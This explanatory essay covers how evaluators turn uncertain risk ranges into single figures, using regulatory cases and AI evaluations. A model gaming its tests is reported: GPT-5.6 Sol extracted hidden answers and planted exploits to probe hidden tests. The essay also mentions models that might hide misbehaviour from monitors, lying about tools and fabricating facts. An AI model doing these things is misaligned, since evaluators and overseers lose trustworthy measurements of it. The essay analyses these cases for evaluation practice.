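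The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a different approach in its 1986 safety goals. It decided to compare mean estimates of risk with its numerical targets, and asked analysts to show separately how far the results could vary and which assumptions caused the variation. A mean still takes account of very bad possibilities. If the uncertainty about a risk follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, and the 95th percentile is 10 times the median, then the mean is 2.7 times the median and lies at about the 76th percentile. If the 95th percentile is 30 times the median, the mean rises to 8.5 times the median, at about the 85th percentile. A regulator who uses the mean therefore reports a higher figure when the uncertainty is greater, without choosing a safety factor. The method still needs a defensible distribution, and engineers with records of pump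 and valve failures have more to base one on than an evaluator with no tests on a tenth of the traffic.

### How caution compounds

The Superfund estimates show how caution compounds when several people each add a little. Viscusi and Gayer multiply four factors, each set at its 95th percentile, and put the chance that the true risk is at least as high as the product at 6.25 in a million. That number is 0.05 to the fourth power, the chance that all four factors exceed their 95th percentiles at once. The correct chance is greater, because the product can also be that high when one factor is extremely large and another is ordinary.

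If n factors are independent and lognormal with equal spread, the product of their 95th percentiles is 1.645 × √n standard deviations above the median risk on a log scale. This is because each factor's 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above its median on that scale, and adding the n logarithms multiplies this distance by n but the standard deviation by only √n. For three factors, the product is 2.85 standard deviations above the median, or at about the 99.8th percentile. For four, it is 3.29 standard deviations above, and the chance of a higher risk is about 5 in 10,000.

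In the table, each factor's 95th percentile is set at three times its median. The last three columns give multiples of the product's median.

| Factors | Percentile reached | Product of the 95th percentiles | True 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 99th | 9 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 27 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 99.95th | 81 | 9 | 2.4 |

With three factors, an analyst who wanted to be 95% sure of not understating the risk would report 6.7 times the median. Multiplying three cautious inputs gives 27 times the median, which is four times as high as intended and about 14 times the mean. The overstatement is smaller if one factor is much more uncertain than the rest, and it disappears if the factors always rise and fall together.

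An AI evaluation can go wrong in the same way if one team estimates how many people would try to misuse a model, another how often it would help them, and a third how often they would then succeed. Each team may add its own allowance for uncertainty without knowing that the others have too.

The identified range behaves differently because it doesn't come with probabilities. Suppose that between 10% and 50% of the assistant's harmful answers lead somebody to act on them. The share of uses that end in such an act is then between 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0009 and 0.109 × 0.5 = 0.0545. At a cost ratio of 9, minimax regret gives 0.049 for this share. If two evaluators instead each calculated a cautious figure for one of the two ranges, 0.099 and 0.46, the product would be 0.046. This is slightly less cautious than they intended, because multiplying two points that are nine-tenths of the way up their ranges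 gives a point less than nine-tenths of the way up the combined range.

Multiplying cautious figures can give a result that is too high or too low, depending on whether the uncertainty comes with probabilities. In both cases, the analyst should combine the ranges or distributions first and add caution once, at the end.

### Caution that two people add

Readers can misuse a figure even when the evaluator has calculated it correctly. Suppose a company receives the figure 0.099, mistakes it for a best estimate, and doubles it to be safe. It now plans for a risk of 0.198, although the assistant's risk can't exceed 0.109.

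The company could also withhold a product that it would release under any of the decision rules. Suppose the evaluator can defend the limit of 20 times the tested failure rate, and so reports 0.027 at a cost ratio of 9. The break-even risk is 0.05, but the company allows for error by releasing only products with a reported risk below half of that, or 0.025. The assistant fails this test, even though its risk is at most 0.029, because the evaluator's cautious figure and the company's margin both allow for the same uncertainty.

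Two reasonable people can end up correcting twice for the same concern. Suppose the evaluator and the company's safety officer both consider underestimating the risk nine times as bad as overestimating it. The evaluator reports a figure nine-tenths of the way up the assistant's range, 0.099. The safety officer knows the upper limit but not that the evaluator has already made this adjustment, and so moves the figure nine-tenths of the remaining distance, to 0.108. That figure would be right if underestimating were 99 times as bad, which neither of them believes.

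Readers may also overcorrect for an evaluator's caution. A manager who has heard that evaluators always exaggerate might halve 0.099 to 0.0495 and release the assistant because the result is just below 0.05. If the next evaluator reports a figure with no caution built in, the manager may halve that too. Evaluators who expect this have a reason to exaggerate more, and the figures gradually stop being informative.

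One-sided ranges can mislead in a similar way. The 2019 paper by Viscusi and colleagues describes a US government estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2050. The central value was $69 and the 95th percentile was $212, but the report didn't give the 5th percentile, so readers could see how far the damage might exceed the central value but not how far it might fall below it.

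### What a reader needs to undo the caution

A reader who knows the cautious figure, the cost ratio and that the loss is linear can't recover the range. At a cost ratio of 9, a figure of 0.099 fits both a range of 0 to 0.11 (midpoint 0.055) and a range of 0.09 to 0.1 (midpoint 0.095). If the break-even risk is 0.06, a company using minimax regret would release a product with the first range and withhold a product with the second.

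If the evaluator also states one end of the range, the reader can work out the other. At a cost ratio of 9, the figure of 0.099 is nine-tenths of the way up the range. If the lower end is 0.009, the width is (0.099 − 0.009) × 10/9 = 0.1, and the upper end is 0.109. The reader can then calculate the figure for other cost ratios, such as 0.059 for equal costs or 0.084 for a ratio of 3. Printing both ends, together with the cost ratio and the form of the loss, is simpler. The form matters because squared loss with a ratio of 9 also gives 0.084.

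An evaluator who used a prior has to report more, because the ends of the range don't determine the figure. Under linear loss the figure is a quantile, but a company deciding on release needs the mean, and readers can't convert one into the other without knowing the prior. The "cautious" figure can be lower than the mean, as it was for the evaluator who gave a 5% chance to failure on every untested request. The report should state the mean and describe the prior.

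Readers also need to know which assumptions set the ends of the range, because a company that rejects one of them must replace the range before changing anything else. If the final figure comes from multiplying several factors, the report should give a central value and a cautious value for each, so that readers can see how the factors produced a figure 27 times the median. The report should list sampling error separately, because more tests of the same kind can reduce it.

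For the assistant, all of this fits into a short paragraph:

> Deployment risk is between 0.009 and 0.109. We assume that on 90% of its traffic the assistant behaves as it did in tests, and we assume nothing about the other 10%. Sampling error widens the range by about 0.002 at each end. We report 0.099, which minimises the largest possible loss if underestimating risk is nine times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount. If the two errors were equally bad, the figure would be 0.059. Neither figure includes any other safety margin.

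The Greensboro experiment suggests that readers may give more weight to whichever number comes last, so evaluators should also put the two ends of the range in the same order in every report. A fixed order won't remove the bias, but it will stop one system from looking safer than another only because its evaluator listed the low end last.

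## How do AI developers and evaluators settle on one level in practice?

In the best-documented cases, developers and evaluators turned uncertain results into one level without stating a decision rule or the relative weight they gave to each kind of error. Readers can infer both from what they did, much as Tetenov inferred a ratio of 102 from the 5% significance test, but these inferences are interpretations.

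### One model, three time horizons

In June, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol was difficult to measure because it cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in another it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

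METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Scoring it as success gives more than 270 hours, and leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours.

When Sol cheated, nobody learned whether it could have solved the task without cheating, so each of these attempts is a missing outcome, like the assistant's untested requests. Scoring them all as failures or all as successes gives the two ends of a range. Leaving them out assumes they are missing at random, which is hard to believe here. Leaving them out also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The 95% interval around 71 hours runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

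If 11.3 and 270 hours are the ends of the range, and sampling error is ignored, the possible figures are far apart.

| Rule | Time horizon in hours |
|---|---|
| Score cheating as failure | 11 |
| Minimax regret, errors measured as ratios, equal costs | 55 |
| Leave out cheating | 71 |
| Minimax regret, equal costs | 141 |
| Minimax regret, errors measured as ratios, cost ratio 9 | 197 |
| Minimax regret, cost ratio 9 | 244 |
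| Upper end of the range | 270 or more |

A time horizon measures capability, not deployment risk, and a more capable model isn't necessarily more harmful. But people use time horizons to judge how much damage a model could do, so understating one is usually more dangerous than overstating it. Someone who relied on 11.3 hours alone would be treating understatement as almost harmless. Relying on 71 hours implies that understating is about 0.3 times as bad as overstating if errors are measured in hours, or 1.4 times as bad if they are measured as ratios.

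Minimax regret doesn't give a stable answer either, because 270 hours isn't a true upper end. METR says only that the estimate lies beyond 270 hours, far outside the range where it considers its tasks reliable. If the upper end were 1,000 hours instead of 270, the midpoint would rise from 141 to 506 hours and the geometric mean from 55 to 106.

METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. This was a change from its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes and a point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. That estimate is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, which is what minimax regret gives if errors are measured as ratios and overestimates and underestimates are equally bad. The match may be a coincidence, since the geometric mean of Sol's 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours is 14.1 hours, not 11.3.

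The choice of score also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. With a score of 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

Even without a usable figure, METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. This approach resembles minimising expected loss with a prior based on earlier models. Readers cannot infer the cost ratio because METR stated neither a probability nor the time horizon at which it would consider a model Critical.

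A prior based on a trend is reasonable while the trend holds, but least reliable for a model that breaks the trend, which is the case an evaluator most needs to catch. OpenAI, the developer, also provided the benchmark scores used as evidence and could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

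METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. The same kind of monitoring couldn't establish whether the model was safer or better at hiding its behaviour.

### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels of capability that require safeguards. A model is rated High in biology, the level below Critical, if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks, and treated it as High. OpenAI says in the agent's system card, which reports its safety tests, that it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached the threshold.

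The results were mixed. The agent was better than earlier models at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but worse than the median expert. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while an earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts saw substantial potential for it to help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

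OpenAI adds that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that its confidence intervals cover only the variation between attempts at the same problems. The evidence therefore supported a range that included the threshold, and OpenAI acted on the upper part of that range. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak as saying that he couldn't be sure whether the model could help a novice in this way, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

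Minimax loss considers only the worst case, but other rules can lead to the same decision. Under minimax regret, a company treats the model as High whenever missing safeguards would be worse than unnecessary ones. Under expected loss, Jiang and Yang's approval rule applies. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has reached the threshold would treat it as High only if they considered missing safeguards more than 9 times as bad as unnecessary ones. At a 1% chance, the figure rises to 99 times. OpenAI gave no probability, so its decision suggests only that it considered missing safeguards worse than unnecessary ones.

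Safeguards also let a developer be cautious with much less disruption than withholding a product would cause. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity. Automated monitors send suspicious requests to a less capable model, and OpenAI predicts on its *Cyber Safety* page that this will affect a very small portion of traffic. If missing a threshold would cause great harm and the safeguards inconvenience few people, the harm can far outweigh the inconvenience even for a company with no special dislike of risk. OpenAI might have decided differently if its only cautious option had been to cancel the release.

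In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI says it acted because it "cannot rule out" that the model reaches the High threshold. It had reasoned similarly about the "thinking" version of GPT-5, which it treated as High in biology without definitive evidence.

Taken literally, a rule of acting whenever a level can't be ruled out would cover many more models. If capability tests give only a lower bound, they can't rule out High for any model that falls just short. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, the predecessor of GPT-5.3-Codex, was very capable in cybersecurity but did not reach High, and it expected models to cross the threshold soon. OpenAI also rated ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity, although it described those results too as probable lower bounds. The company presumably judged some possibilities too unlikely to count. For biology, it partly explained that judgement by saying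 that earlier models had been close to High and that a series of small improvements could take a model over the threshold. It didn't say how unlikely a possibility must be to be ruled out.

NTI's *Risky Business*, an assessment by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers. One drawback is that a label alone doesn't show whether the developer measured that level of capability or assumed it as a precaution. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI says only in the system card that it is treating the model as High. Readers of the announcement who add their own allowance for uncertainty will count the same uncertainty twice.

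### A safety margin of no fixed size

AI companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of this code covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to include a safety margin when judging this.

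The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and take three kinds of uncertainty into account. The risk itself may change, for instance if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong because testers failed to bring out the model's abilities, and inaccuracy in similar past assessments is another reason to doubt it. Safeguards may also fail, or people may get around them.

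Measure 4.1, which contains these requirements, doesn't specify how large the margin should be or whether a company should add it to a best estimate or to the upper end of a range. Suppose the assistant's company accepts a deployment risk of at most 0.05 and starts from the 0.01 failure rate in its tests. With a margin of 0.03, the figure is 0.04 and the company can release the assistant. A margin of 0.049 would raise the figure to the midpoint of the range and a margin of 0.099 would raise it to the top, and either would stop the release.

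Under minimax regret, any margin below 0.04 corresponds to a cost ratio below about 0.7. A company could therefore report adding a safety margin while in effect treating overestimation as the worse mistake.

The code gives regulators some ways to notice this. Before releasing a model, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, describes the safety margins and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The company must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model. It can estimate risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, instead of reducing the evidence to a single number. It can also use a word such as "moderate", which would make a margin much harder to check.

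A fixed margin would also have problems. The code covers harms as different as cyberattacks and loss of control, and companies must define their risk tiers mainly in terms of capabilities, so a margin of 0.05 would mean little for a score on a virology test. Leaving the size open lets companies adapt the margin to the harm, but two companies with identical evidence can then reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the code. Separate allowances for the risk, the assessment and the safeguards could also compound, as they did in the Superfund estimates.

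### Forecasting failures from past conversations

Companies can measure how accurate their assessments have been by making numerical forecasts before release and checking them afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. They took a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After release, the researchers checked the forecast by applying the same grading to real conversations with the new model.

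The researchers tested their method mainly on GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. They finalized their predictions before looking at the outcomes, but they had improved the method after the release, so these were not strictly advance forecasts. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for some of the 20 categories.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous model | Observed divided by forecast |
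|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 | 21 |
| Support for extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 | 2.5 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 | 1.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
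| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 | 0.7 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 0.7 |

Across three releases, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 84% of the cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories overall, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least that factor.

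The errors were also larger and more common on the low side. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, 7 were too high and 1 matched to the decimal place given. Nine of the low forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5, and none of the high ones were. Williams and colleagues describe accuracy mainly with a logarithmic measure, on which a forecast three times too high is as bad as one three times too low, so it doesn't show the direction of the errors.

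A company could use this record to set a margin. If errors are measured as ratios and overestimates are as bad as underestimates, the company minimizes expected loss by multiplying each forecast by the median ratio of observed to forecast values, about 1.2. If underestimating is nine times as bad as overestimating, it would instead use the 90% quantile of that ratio, between 3.0 and 3.5. These factors are rough because they come from one release and, at the extreme, depend on only two or three categories, but they are based on measured errors rather than a general feeling that caution is wise.

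The method could help with the assistant's untested tenth, because a random sample of past traffic includes rare languages and very long conversations in their usual proportions. Suppose the company replays 10,000 requests sent to an earlier version and finds 120 harmful answers, which gives a forecast of 0.012. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.036, which is below the break-even risk of 0.05. If the error were as large as it was for the calculator behaviour, the true risk would be about 0.25. OpenAI's factors come from a different product and much rarer failures, so the company would need to build its own record.

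Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5. They have since fixed the main suspected cause. The replayed conversations also gave models few signs that they were being tested.

The sample excluded business customers, programming traffic and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts provide little information about them. The comparison uses the same grader before and after release, so the grader's mistakes can affect both rates, and close agreement doesn't prove that either rate is right. A new feature may lead people to make requests that no earlier conversation contains. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1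 million.

Outside evaluators usually can't see a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

### Estimating answers that almost never appear

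A model's answers to the same question vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but 74% of them led to at least one harmful answer when it answered each request 10,000 times.

If the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who samples 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing no harm at all. Angell and colleagues avoid this problem with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create a version that gives harmful answers more readily, sample answers from that version, and correct for the alteration:

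estimated chance of harm = average of [h × (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)].

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000.

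This reduces sampling error for a given question, but deployment risk also depends on which questions people ask and how they word them. The researchers had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a model called Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer with the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst of 25 rewordings. If 100 of the assistant's users asked such a question, the expected number of harmful answers could be from about 0.0001 to 19, depending on how they worded it.

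Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among questions that the evaluator hasn't tried. If a share s of questions has a chance of harm above some limit, the probability that at least one of n new questions exceeds the limit is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

With s = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 63%. The forecasts were reliable when the researchers split their own reworded questions at random into a test set and a "deployment" set. Real users might ask quite different questions, as in the assistant's untested tenth. The worst case helps in anticipating a determined attacker, while a company weighing total harm against total benefit needs the average.

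The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often lack, and it relies on another model to detect harm. The experiments tested small models that don't reason before answering, and only on single questions, so it is unclear how well the results apply to agents that work for hours.

### What published frameworks leave open

Even with better measurements, a company needs a rule for comparing them with a threshold. The EU code requires a justification but lets the company choose the rule. OpenAI's explanations for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex show which way it decided, but not how much evidence would have made it decide the other way. Neither the code's measures on risk acceptance nor those explanations specify a cost ratio or which point in a range a company should compare with its threshold.

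In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue from their experience at Microsoft that no single passing score suits every product. They propose keeping a written record of the claim each decision depends on, what the evidence leaves unresolved, and who accepted the remaining uncertainty. They say evaluators shouldn't invent a threshold from a test score when no threshold is defensible. They also warn against treating the failure rate in tests designed to find failures as the rate in ordinary use. They offer the record as a reporting aid, which they haven't tested systematically, and leave the acceptable level of risk to the decision-maker.

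Their record allows "insufficient evidence" as a result, which accurately describes what the assistant's tests show about a limit of 0.05. But the company still has to decide what to do with the assistant. Its as-if risk is above 0.05 if it withholds the assistant until somebody tests the remaining tenth, and below 0.05 if it releases the assistant to everyone in the meantime.
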